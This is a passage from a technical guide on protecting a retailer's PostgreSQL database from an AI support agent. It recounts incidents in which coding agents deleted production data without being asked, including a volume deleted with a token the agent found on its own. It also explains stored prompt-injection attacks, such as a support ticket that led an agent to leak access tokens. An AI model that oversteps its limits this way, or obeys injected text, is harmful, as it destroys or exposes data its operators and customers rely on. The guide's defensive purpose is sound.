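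A superuser always bypasses row security. AWS says a superuser can also read stored credentials and end other users' sessions, and it also advises against using the main administrative accounts on its hosted databases.

An ordinary role can gain an owner's rights without anyone noticing. PostgreSQL roles can be members of other roles, and members usually inherit what the group can do, including its rights as an owner. If an administrator adds `support_agent` to a "developers" group that owns the orders table, the grants above still look the same, but they no longer limit what the agent can do to that table. Before the agent goes live, staff should connect to a test copy as `support_agent` and try the actions it must not be able to perform.

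Row policies also exempt some operations by design. They don't apply to the command that empties a whole table, so the retailer has to withhold the separate privilege for that command, as the script above does. The checks that keep tables consistent with one another bypass the policies too.

### Functions that run with their owner's rights

The refund function is declared `SECURITY DEFINER`, so it runs with its owner's privileges instead of the caller's. This lets it write to the refunds table, which the agent can't do directly. The agent could misuse those privileges by passing bad arguments, making the function a confused deputy, so the function has to check every argument itself.

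The refund function's owner, `refund_writer`, should have as little power as possible. If a superuser owned the function, a programming error in it might expose the whole database. `refund_writer` can't log in and can only read ordered items, change their refund totals and add refunds, so an error could produce bad refunds but couldn't drop a table.

The `search_path` line sets where PostgreSQL looks for the tables the function uses. Crunchy Data's *CREATE FUNCTION* warns that without this line, a caller could create a temporary table with the same name as a real one, and the function would use the temporary table instead. Listing the temporary schema last prevents this.

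PostgreSQL also lets every role call a new function unless someone revokes that right. The script therefore creates the function and revokes public access in one transaction, so that it is never open to everyone. The retailer's older functions may still be open to every role. If one of them runs with its owner's rights and can cancel any order, the agent can probably call it, whatever the column grants are. Staff should list every function that `support_agent` can call and revoke its access to those it doesn't need. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* recommends tight control over who may define functions and triggers, because other people can run that code without meaning to.

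The cap limits each refund but not their total. One query can call a function once for every row of a table, so a single request could refund every item sold that day, and the day's loss could reach $1.2 million.

The function therefore also needs a limit on the daily total. If all of the agent's 400 daily writes were $30 refunds, they would total $12,000, so a limit at that level would not block normal work and would cut the worst-case daily loss by a factor of 100.

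### A permitted update with the wrong value

If the agent leaves out the WHERE clause and tries to write one address to every open order, the policy blocks the change only for packed orders. The role has permission to update the address column.

A trigger can catch a missing WHERE clause because it can check what the update changed. It could count the rows changed by the agent's statement and raise an error if there was more than one, which would make PostgreSQL cancel the whole update. The agent could still send thousands of separate updates, but that would take a persistent fault, whereas omitting the clause takes only one mistake.

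Suppose the agent updates the right order but enters 42 Mill Road instead of 24. The role has the privilege, the order has not been packed, the trigger counts one row, and both addresses exist, so PostgreSQL commits the change. A constraint could have refused an impossible postcode, but nothing in the database shows which house on the street is the customer's. PostgreSQL would also commit a $30 refund for a kettle that arrived intact, because nothing in the database shows whether the kettle was damaged.

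More rules in PostgreSQL won't catch these two errors, because the facts that would expose them aren't in the orders and refunds tables. The correct house number is in the customer's ticket, so the MCP server or a member of staff could compare it with the update before the commit. The kettle's condition isn't recorded anywhere, so the retailer would have to ask for a photograph or accept the loss.

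## Other routes to live data: hosting interfaces and migration tools

A narrow role and a careful refund function protect the retailer's data from SQL statements sent under that role, but not from requests that take another route. Anyone who can delete the disk that holds PostgreSQL's files can delete the tables without sending a statement. Other programs send statements under more powerful roles, in response to commands that contain no SQL. Each of a database's write paths has its own seam.

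### Paths that carry no SQL from the agent

| Write path | What the agent sends | Where something can last refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | A web request that names a database or a disk | The hosting provider |
| Schema-migration tool | A command, from which the tool produces SQL | PostgreSQL, under the tool's role |
| Deployment pipeline | A change to the shop's code | PostgreSQL, under the pipeline's role |
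| Storage volume | A command that deletes or overwrites files | The database server's operating system |
| Backup settings | A web request or an edited settings file | The system that keeps the backups |

The control plane is the hosting provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting databases, storage volumes and backups. A storage volume is a virtual disk, which on a rented server holds the database's files. People usually use the control plane through a web page. Programs use its API, a set of requests that the provider's servers accept from anyone with a valid token, a secret string that works like a password.

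A schema migration is a change to the structure of the tables, such as a new column. Programmers save each one as a file, and a migration tool runs the files in order. A deployment pipeline installs new versions of the shop's software and often runs any new migrations at the same time. An agent that can add a file to the shop's code may therefore cause SQL to run hours later without having a database password. The pipeline's role usually owns the tables, so PostgreSQL will block very little, and the last real check is the person who reviews the code.

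Backup settings are easy to forget because changing them leaves the live data intact. They belong on the list because backups rank above every other asset. An agent might switch off the nightly copy to free space. A well-meant repair can also destroy backups. According to the hosting provider Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, restoring one of its volume backups removes every newer one, and wiping a volume deletes all of that volume's backups.

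### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database, which Railway hosted. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the fullest account, which he wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion:

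1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token for Railway's API, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
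4. It sent a single request, which identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. The database and its volume backups disappeared together, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

On this path, the request could only be blocked at Railway's API. PostgreSQL never received the request, so no grant, row policy or trigger would have made a difference.

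On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his account, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

### Two accounts of the token

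Crane writes that he did not know a token made for managing domains could delete a production volume, and that Railway gave no warning when his company created it. He says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one is "effectively root".

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Abdelwahab, describes four kinds of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a user can also grant permissions to an outside application. The PocketOS token was the broadest kind, covering the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

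The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because Crane describes what the token was for and Abdelwahab describes what it could do. Only the people who created the token knew its purpose, and Railway's API checked only its scope.

The sources conflict on whether a narrower token was available. A copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* from August 2025 already describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. He seems to have been right that they could not be limited by operation. The current table in Railway's *Public API* lists tokens limited to an account, a workspace or an environment, but none that can change domains and not delete volumes.

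### What PocketOS lost

Several early reports described the data loss as permanent. Techzine wrote that data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered", and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were gone. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss" in a summary the site labels as AI-generated.

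Those reports are out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that Crane wrote on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that the customer is running again "with all their data". He describes "disaster backups" that Railway keeps off-site whether or not a customer has set up their own, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used. He also says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's web interface. The claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway, and no outsider appears to have checked it.

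The widely reported "30-hour outage" also needs correcting. The figure probably comes from when Crane wrote his account. By then, his customers were already working again, on three-month-old data. News of the recovery came about three days after the deletion.

### Which single change would have stopped it

Another line in the prompt probably wouldn't have. Crane says the project already had explicit safety rules, and the agent deleted the volume anyway.

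A narrower token would have been both useful and safe only if it was restricted to domain changes. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, but it would also have been useless for Crane's task if the domains belonged to the live service. A token for the production environment would have worked for that task, but judging by Railway's table, it could also have deleted the volume.

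Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't meet that requirement, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can also find its name. Approval through a separate channel would have worked as long as the agent couldn't read the messages. Because the API would enforce it, it would also have protected the volume from everyone else who held the token. But only the provider can add such a check. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the API, which keeps the data recoverable but doesn't block the request.

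PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach without waiting for Railway to change anything. The request would then have failed for lack of a credential, unless the agent found another one, which could happen on a developer's own computer. Railway advises coding agents to use its command-line tool, which saves the user's login session on the same machine. A container holding only the files for the staging task would have excluded both the token and the saved session. The best safeguard for a customer was therefore to restrict which files entered the agent's environment.

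### A live database in the wrong field

Prisma makes a migration tool of the same name. To plan a migration, versions before Prisma 8 use a shadow database, a temporary second database in which the tool can rehearse changes. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains how the main development command uses it to look for unexpected changes:

1. Prisma creates an empty shadow database. If the developer has supplied the address of an existing one, Prisma resets that database instead.
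2. It runs the project's entire migration history there.
3. It reads the resulting structure and compares it with the development database.
4. It reports any differences, such as a column that someone added by hand.

Some hosting providers don't let a program create and delete databases, so their customers have to set up the shadow database themselves and give Prisma its address. The documentation warns them not to enter the address of their main database, "as that might delete all the data in your database". Madden (2026) adds in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

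In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that an agent had made this mistake. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to 28 July and says it "reportedly" happened, since the story relies on that one developer's account. Madden also mentions it but cites posts on X, which add little independent evidence.

The most detailed report is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), written in Russian. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, directly to a live database at Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the schema. It ran Prisma's `migrate diff` command, which compares two versions of a schema, and named the live database as the shadow database. Prisma then reset the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set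 of migration files.

The reset affected all 22 tables, and two were lost entirely because the old files didn't include them. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The story is at least technically plausible. According to Prisma's documentation, `migrate diff` needs a shadow database when it reads a project's migration files, and Prisma resets a shadow database specified by its address.

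People can make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer, azarapersi, describes typing the same command with a production address and finding no tables left in a database that had been healthy, with 66 migrations applied. Railway said in an automated reply that it could not restore data lost through a user's own actions, so other customers can't count on a rescue like the one at PocketOS. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't help either, because the volume remains and only its contents are gone. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) includes a support reply that makes the same distinction between a deleted volume and a wiped one.

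### "Production" as a label

In both Prisma reports, the tool treated a live database as disposable because someone had put the database's address in the wrong field, and it had no test that could have detected the mistake. Madden describes an earlier case in which an agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production, and the tool had no check for that either.

The PocketOS case fits this explanation only in part. Abdelwahab writes that people know the difference between staging and production "even when the API treats them the same". But Railway enforces the difference when a token is restricted to one environment. "Production" can be more than a label if the credential carries that restriction and the system that receives it checks it.

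Prisma has tried to prevent such accidents by adding checks to individual commands. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, version 6.15.0 asks for explicit consent if it detects that an agent is running the reset command. In July, Prisma (2026) extended the check to a second command that can discard data, but the accident reported eleven days later involved a third command. Like a list of forbidden SQL words, a list of guarded commands has to be complete to work.

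The tool could also compare the two addresses and stop if they match. That would catch simple copying errors, but it could miss others because one database can have several addresses. On Railway, for example, the same PostgreSQL server may have both a private and a public address.

Prisma 8 removes the shadow database, which is a much better fix than a warning. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the schema, without connecting to any database, so nobody can enter the wrong address at that stage.

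Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version. A migration will run only if the database is at the migration's starting version. Madden says this stops a migration run with the wrong connection string, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. If staging and production are both at version 12, a migration meant for staging will run on production, because the marker doesn't record which database is which.

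It would be safer to mark the disposable databases. A tool could refuse to wipe any database that doesn't contain a record that permits it. This would protect a production database even if nobody had labelled it.

The retailer can get much of this protection from PostgreSQL itself by giving its test tools a role that doesn't exist on the production server. If someone enters the production address by mistake, the login fails. Production migrations still need a powerful role, but only the deployment pipeline should hold its password. Prisma's *Development and production* describes a separate command for production migrations, which applies pending migrations without resetting the database or using a shadow database.

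### Tracing backwards from the assets

A team that maps connections outward from the agent will include only the ones it knows about. At PocketOS, such a diagram would have shown a coding agent and a staging environment, and a token stored for domain settings would hardly have seemed relevant. The team would have found that token by starting from the production volume and listing every credential that could delete it.

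The method works as follows:

1. Choose an asset, starting with the highest-ranked.
2. List every identity that can alter or delete it. This includes database roles, accounts and tokens at the hosting provider, storage keys and users of the server's operating system.
3. Find every place that holds a credential for each identity, including laptops, old settings files and the deployment pipeline.
4. For each place, ask who can read it and which programs will use the credential on someone else's behalf. If another credential protects the place, trace that one too.
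5. Stop when the trace reaches the agent, or reaches only people and programs that the agent can't influence. Record each path that leads to the agent, along with its seam.

In step 2, the team has to judge each credential by what it permits rather than by its name. Step 4 covers programs as well as readers because a program can act as a confused deputy, misusing a credential that the agent never sees.

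Suppose the retailer rents its database server and storage from a hosting provider. It has also begun to ask for photographs of damaged goods, so that the agent can check whether a kettle really arrived cracked. The web shop saves the photographs in the provider's storage service. An administrator has given the container's proxy a storage key so that the agent can fetch them. A trace that starts from the backups might look like this:

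| Identity that can delete backups | Where its credential is | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's account at the provider | A password manager | No |
| Nightly backup program | A file on the database server | Only by breaking into that server |
| Deployment pipeline | The pipeline's settings | Only by changing the shop's code |
| Storage key for photographs | The container's proxy | Yes |

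The last row is there because the nightly copies and the archived change log are in the same storage account as the photographs, and the key lets its holder read and delete everything in that account. If the agent writes a faulty script to tidy up old photographs, the script may send a request to delete the backup folder instead. The storage service is on the proxy's list of approved destinations, so the proxy adds the key and forwards the request, and the storage service deletes the backups.

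A diagram of the SQL connection does not show this route, because the request never reaches the MCP server or PostgreSQL. Even a diagram that included the storage service would probably label it "photographs". The agent has destroyed the retailer's most valuable asset, although no secrets have leaked from the container and the agent's database role is properly restricted.

The retailer can fix this easily by moving the backups to a separate account and replacing the key with one that can only read the photographs. It could also configure the proxy to block deletions, but the storage service carries them out, so the restriction belongs in the key that the service checks.

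Tracing order accuracy in the same way leads to the deployment pipeline, whose role can change the formula that calculates prices. The support agent can't use this route because it has no access to the shop's code. If the retailer later adds a coding agent, that agent could affect order accuracy through the pipeline without any change to the database.

Some copies of the retailer's credentials may be stored in its hosting provider's systems, which the retailer can't inspect. Railway's incident report of November 2026 describes an attacker who obtained a credential meant only for building customers' software. Another internal system also accepted it, and the attacker eventually decrypted stored settings belonging to up to 1.85 percent of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings can include passwords that an application needs to run. The retailer can list the provider as a place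 where its credentials are stored and keep each credential's permissions narrow.

The trace also depends on complete lists of tokens and the files that contain them. A provider can list the tokens it has issued, but not the files people have copied them into. The retailer can search its computers for text that looks like a token, but may miss some. If a token can delete backups and nobody knows who uses it, the retailer should revoke it at a quiet hour and see what stops working.

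## Database text that the agent reads as instructions

The write paths so far run from the agent to the database, but text also reaches the agent when the host puts database rows into a prompt. Some of that text comes from strangers, because customers write the tickets and enter the names and delivery addresses on their orders.

### Stored prompt injection

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where someone directly tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem. Prompt injection is the developer's problem too, because an injected instruction can make the agent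 use any of its tools.

In the stored form, the text stays in a database until an agent reads it, which may be months later. Whoever wrote it needs no connection to the agent. If the retailer restores a backup, the text comes back with the other rows. The text can also pass through several systems before it reaches the agent. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security researchers Zenity Labs that relied on a common set-up, in which support emails automatically become tickets in a software team's task tracker. A coding agent read the ticket. The harmful text looked like a fault to investigate, so a filter that searched for obvious commands might well have missed it.

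### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection doesn't

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Suppose the shop's order page pastes whatever the customer types into a line of SQL. A customer who types SQL instead of an order number can then change what the query does. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the input belongs:

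`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = $1;`

The shop sends PostgreSQL the statement and the customer's input separately. PostgreSQL parses the statement before it fills in the input, so the input can never become part of a command. If a customer types an instruction to delete every order, PostgreSQL rejects it as an invalid order number.

A language model has no equivalent of `$1`, the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a parameterised SQL query. The host can put markers around a ticket and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the model receives the instructions, the markers and the ticket as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to give the operator's words more weight, and newer models are harder to fool, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the ticket only as data.

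Parameterised queries don't help here either. If the shop uses one to save a ticket, PostgreSQL correctly stores the customer's words exactly as written. A request for a larger refund in that text becomes dangerous only when a model reads it.

Some companies sell filters that are supposed to detect such sentences. Willison is suspicious of them and says that catching 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security. The arithmetic supports him. If a filter misses 5 percent of attempts independently, the chance that at least one of 20 tickets gets through is

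1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Someone who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 a team called General Analysis showed what stored prompt injection can do to a database. They used a support system hosted by Supabase, and an agent in the code editor Cursor that connected to it through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises the attack, which went roughly as follows:

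1. An outsider filed a support ticket that contained instructions for an agent.
2. A developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent read them under a role that was exempt from row-level security.
4. The model treated the outsider's text as part of its task. It read a private table of access tokens and added the contents to the ticket as a new message.
5. The outsider could then open the ticket and read the tokens.

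The developer's request was harmless, and no one broke into anything. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using the developer's access on behalf of whoever wrote the ticket.

This was a staged attack on a test system. In its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through the MCP server. It also denied that the server bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because PostgreSQL enforced its rules as written and those rules exempted the server's role.

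Row-level security applies to the retailer's `support_agent` role, but the role's policy for reading orders lets it see every row, since any customer might write in. So row-level security would not stop the agent from reading another customer's address.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta". An agent can leak data to an attacker if it has

- access to private data,
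- exposure to untrusted content, and
- a way to send data out.

People often create this combination by connecting several tools to one agent, but Supabase's server supplied all three conditions by itself. The third, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. A write to the database can send data out, just as an email or a web request can, if the attacker can read the row afterwards. A team that has sealed the container's network may therefore think it has removed the condition when it hasn't.

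The retailer should therefore ask who can read each value the agent may write:

| What the agent can write | Can the customer see it? | How much it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a ticket | Yes | Any text |
| Ticket status | Yes | A word, or any text if no rule limits the values |
| Delivery address | Yes, on the order page | Several lines of text |
| Refund amount | Yes | One number |

The delivery address is the least obvious risk in this table. The retailer let the agent edit this field to correct mistakes, but an outsider could place a cheap order and have the agent write another customer's details into that order's address field. A check on outgoing replies would not catch this.

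To prevent a leak, the retailer has to remove at least one of the three conditions. It can't remove the untrusted content, because the agent's job is to read customers' messages. It could limit replies to fixed templates and send address changes to staff, but that would take away much of what the agent does. The best option is to restrict the agent's access to private data. If the MCP server fills in the customer's number and returns only that customer's rows, a successful injection can reveal to customers only what they can already see. The agent could then no longer compare tickets, for example to notice that a dozen people have received cracked kettles from the same batch.

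An agent can pass Willison's test and still be unsafe to connect to the refunds table, because the three conditions test for data theft. A harmful write needs only untrusted content and permission to write. If a ticket leads the agent to refund a kettle that arrived intact, the retailer loses $30 even though no private data has leaked.

### Supabase's reply and Willison's objection

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. It recommends using a development database or anonymised records, and layered protections such as input validation, least privilege and manual approval of each tool call. The company says it first wanted to dispute how General Analysis had set up the server, but then accepted that many people who build software with agents work directly on their production databases.

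Supabase said in its reply that it had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had experimented with models that classify dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and the company concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

Two months earlier, Willison had objected that Supabase's documentation needed an explicit warning about prompt injection, which he considered an enormous risk even with a read-only connection. He acknowledged that the documentation already recommended read-only access to a single project, and that read-only access would have closed the route General Analysis used. But the documentation presented this as a way to stop the agent from making unintended changes, so a developer who trusted the agent not to make mistakes would have had little reason to follow the advice.

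He was right about the warning, and Supabase now seems to agree with him. The reply calls prompt injection "the number one concern" even in read-only mode, because the model can still reveal private data in its answer. The Supabase documentation now describes an attack through a support ticket and says that the way Supabase wraps results is "not foolproof".

The reply confusingly restates Willison's conditions "in technical terms" as a model that interprets language, the ability to call tools, and access to private data. That list leaves out untrusted content and a way to send data out, so it describes almost any useful agent and doesn't help a team decide what to remove.

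Supabase's main advice is good for developers building an application, but the retailer can't follow it because its agent exists to change live orders. Supabase advises anyone running the whole system, including the model, to separate the model that plans actions from the one that reads untrusted data.

### The server's current settings

People configure Supabase's hosted server by adding options to its web address. In July 2026 the options that Supabase listed worked like this:

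| Option | If the address leaves it out | If the address includes it |
|---|---|---|
| `read_only` | The agent can write | SQL runs under a read-only PostgreSQL user, and other tools that make changes are off |
| `project_ref` | The agent can reach every project in the account | The agent can reach one project |
| `features` | All groups of tools are on except storage | Only the named groups are on |

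Supabase recommends the first two options by default, and its dashboard fills them in. But the server's installation example uses an address with neither option. Someone who copies it gets an agent that can write to every project in the account. Supabase's changelog (2026) shows no change to these defaults up to early October.

Access tokens have improved more. According to Supabase, a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could until August 2026, when the company began testing a replacement. Since 6 October every customer has been able to limit a token to certain projects and permissions, and the limits also apply to the MCP server. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, read-only permission for the database is enough to call the tool that runs SQL. The list of permissions doesn't make clear whether the tool then refuses writes, so a team should attempt a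 write on a test project before relying on the read-only permission.

In August, Supabase (2026) also introduced a sign-in system for larger companies. With it, every query an employee makes through Claude runs with that employee's own permissions. This is better than sharing one powerful account, but it wouldn't have prevented the demonstration if the developer's own role could read the private table.

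The documentation still relies on people to review each tool call, but this practice may be becoming less common. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default on several plans of Claude Code, its coding agent, according to Willison's page *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026).

### Choosing the plan before reading the ticket

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that someone will eventually fool the model. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six designs that restrict what an agent can do. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

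In the plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its list of actions before it sees any untrusted data, and the host refuses everything else. Suppose the retailer's host asks for a plan to handle ticket 5512 as a damage claim, without showing the model the ticket:

1. Read the ticket and the order it refers to.
2. Check for earlier refunds on that order.
3. Call the refund function once.
4. Write a reply to the ticket.

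If the ticket contains an instruction to change an address or look up another customer, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step. The ticket can still influence the details of each step. It might cause the model to choose the wrong item or amount, but the refund function's limits apply, so the worst result is one undeserved refund of up to $100 and a misleading reply.

The steps in the plan have to be narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. A malicious file could still cause it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public drive. At the retailer, a plan with the step "run a query" would restrict almost nothing.

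The design also offers no protection if the untrusted text is part of the original request. If the host passed the ticket to the model and asked for a plan, the customer could influence the plan itself.

This makes the design less useful for a support agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to limit an email assistant very little, because the user has already said what to do and the emails rarely affect the order of the steps. But a support agent has to read the customer's message to find out what needs doing. The retailer could ask customers to choose "damaged item" or "wrong address" from a menu, which can't carry a hidden instruction, and prepare a plan for each choice. But customers who email don't use a menu, and a customer who wants a refund for the kettle and a new address for the replacement doesn't fit either plan. Staff would have to handle those tickets.

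### Letting a program handle the rows

The code-then-execute design goes further by having the model write a program that processes the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that answers questions from a database. If a manager at the retailer asks which products had the most refunds last month, the model can use the table definitions alone to write the query and a script that charts the results. The script shows the chart directly to the manager, so no customer's text enters a prompt.

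A ticket is harder because something has to understand the customer's message. The program can give that job to a second model, a reader that has no tools. For the cracked kettle, the program might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(5512)
items  = items_on_order(ticket.order_id)
item   = ask_reader("Which item arrived damaged?",
                    ticket.text, choices=items)
refund_item(item, item.price)
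send_reply(ticket, template="refund_issued")
```

An injection in the ticket can affect only the model that reads it, and the program accepts only an item from the customer's own order as that model's answer. The customer might get a refund for the wrong item but can't make the agent reveal anything, because the reply is a template.

The drawback is that the first model never receives the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that their database agent can no longer check whether the data it found answers the question. At the retailer, the customer may have written that the kettle is cracked but they would keep it for half the price. The program would still refund the full amount because it has no step for handling such an offer. The model also can't adjust to unexpected data, such as an old table that stores prices in cents.

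Returning the program's output or error messages to the model could help it correct itself, but it could also put the customer's text back in the prompt, because an error message may quote the row that caused it. The program still has to run in the container, since a manager's request might contain text pasted from a malicious website, which could lead the model to write harmful code.

For the retailer, fixed plans suit the common types of ticket, and generated programs suit reports and bulk corrections that don't depend on what customers wrote.

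### Text that the agent has rewritten

Both designs depend on the planning model reading nothing a stranger has influenced. This is hard to ensure if the agent keeps notes. A ticket might say that a customer "doesn't need to send photographs", and the agent might record that in its notes. A month later the note looks like the retailer's own policy, and the model might plan a refund around it.

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested a defence against this problem. Their system signs every note in an agent's memory and records which earlier texts influenced it. It refuses sensitive actions based on notes that derive from an outside source. In a scripted test without a live model, three kinds of attack on the agent's memory all succeeded when the agent was unprotected. Two still succeeded when the notes were only signed, because the agent had written the harmful note itself. The full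 system stopped all three.

A second test used a live model on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, each paired with an attack. One of the six attacks succeeded without any defence, which suggests that current models already resist many simple injections. When Ouyang and Hou deliberately made the agent easier to fool, all six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because zero successes in six attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 40 percent, and the scripted attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

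The system has to estimate how strongly one text influenced another, and it ignores links below a threshold. In one simulation the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

A threshold of 0.30 would catch the first rewriting but miss the fifth. A lower threshold would catch both, though it would probably block legitimate actions more often.

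These results are about tracking notes, so they don't show how well either design would work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their designs with reasoning and case studies.

### A read-only agent and a persuaded employee

Suppose the retailer removes the agent's write access. The agent can only read tickets and prepare a summary for the support staff each morning, and employees make every change themselves.

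The customer who bought the $270 coffee machine submits a ticket with an injected instruction. The summary then reads: "Order 81726: coffee machine returned, $270 refund outstanding." An employee opens the staff refund page and issues the refund, although the customer still has the coffee machine.

The agent's role made no changes to the database, so none of its limits were broken. The refund was written under the staff page's role, which isn't subject to the agent's $100 cap, and the audit log lists the employee. But the agent's output caused the write, so this is one of the agent's write paths. Its seam is PostgreSQL under the staff page's role. A threat model that marked the agent as "read-only, no integrity risk" would have omitted this path.

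This differs from ordinary fraud against support staff, because an employee who reads the ticket can see that the claim comes from a customer and can doubt it. The summary leaves out "the customer says", so the claim looks like something the retailer already knows. An accidental error in the summary would have the same effect without an attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle covers this case, because it also requires that an agent's output not create risks further along. Another of their designs, in which a separate model summarises each ticket, would help a little because a malicious ticket could distort only its own entry. Replacing the summary with a list of database fields would remove the problem, but the list would not serve most of the summary's purpose.

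Changing the refund page is better. The page can look up the warehouse's record of returned goods and show "no return recorded" next to the coffee machine, or refuse the refund until a return arrives. That check doesn't depend on the summary. The retailer has no such record for claims that an item arrived damaged, such as a cracked kettle, so for those the page should show the employee the customer's message and photograph.

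## Copies, approval, limits and undo

Better checks on the refund page help with returned goods, but the agent can still request many wrong writes that nothing in the database contradicts. The retailer can reduce the harm from those writes by having the agent work on a copy, asking a person to approve the result, capping how much the agent can change before somebody notices, and keeping what is needed to undo a change.

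Suppose the postal service changes the postcode of the town of Ashby from 4410 to 4415, and 300 unpacked orders still have the old one. The agent's usual role can change only one order per statement, so the retailer gives it a separate tool for bulk corrections.

### Working on a copy

The bulk tool connects the agent to a branch of the live database. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state that derives from a parent database, can change independently, and shares as much unchanged data with the parent as possible. Because of this sharing, a branch takes much less storage than a full copy. The agent corrects the 300 orders on the branch, and if the result is wrong, staff discard the branch without affecting any customers.

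Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the deletion of Lemkin's database prompted Replit to restrict its agent's access to live data in a similar way. According to Replit, the agent can change an application's development database but can only read its production database, through a read-only replica. Programs find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each environment, so the same code uses the development database in the editor and the live one after publication. This separation is a much stronger protection than a code freeze that exists only in a conversation, but it covers only the databases that Replit manages. If a customer stores the password of another live database among the project's secrets, the agent may be able to use it.

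When a customer publishes a new version, Replit applies the structural changes from the development database to production. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. But it doesn't transfer functions, triggers or grants, so a shop that kept its refund limits in a function could test them successfully in development and then publish without them. If a customer renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename, the column's data is lost.

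Replit's publishing step moves table structures, but the retailer's agent changes rows, which are harder to move. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases with branches and sells a product for this problem, says there is no safe way to merge two database states that have diverged. The point is sound, because if an order has one address on the branch and another in the live database, nothing in the data shows which is right.

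Suppose staff create the branch at nine and finish checking it at eleven. The shop has taken about 3,300 orders in the meantime, and replacing the live database with the branch would erase them. The retailer should apply only the agent's changes, and each one only if the live row still holds the value that the agent started from:

```sql
UPDATE shop.orders
   SET delivery_address = '24 Mill Road, Ashby 4415'
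 WHERE order_id = 81940
   AND delivery_address = '24 Mill Road, Ashby 4410'
   AND status = 'unpacked';
```

If the customer entered a new address at ten, this statement changes no rows, so the new address stays in place. But the branch doesn't include Ashby orders that arrived after nine, so the agent has to search again for the old postcode.

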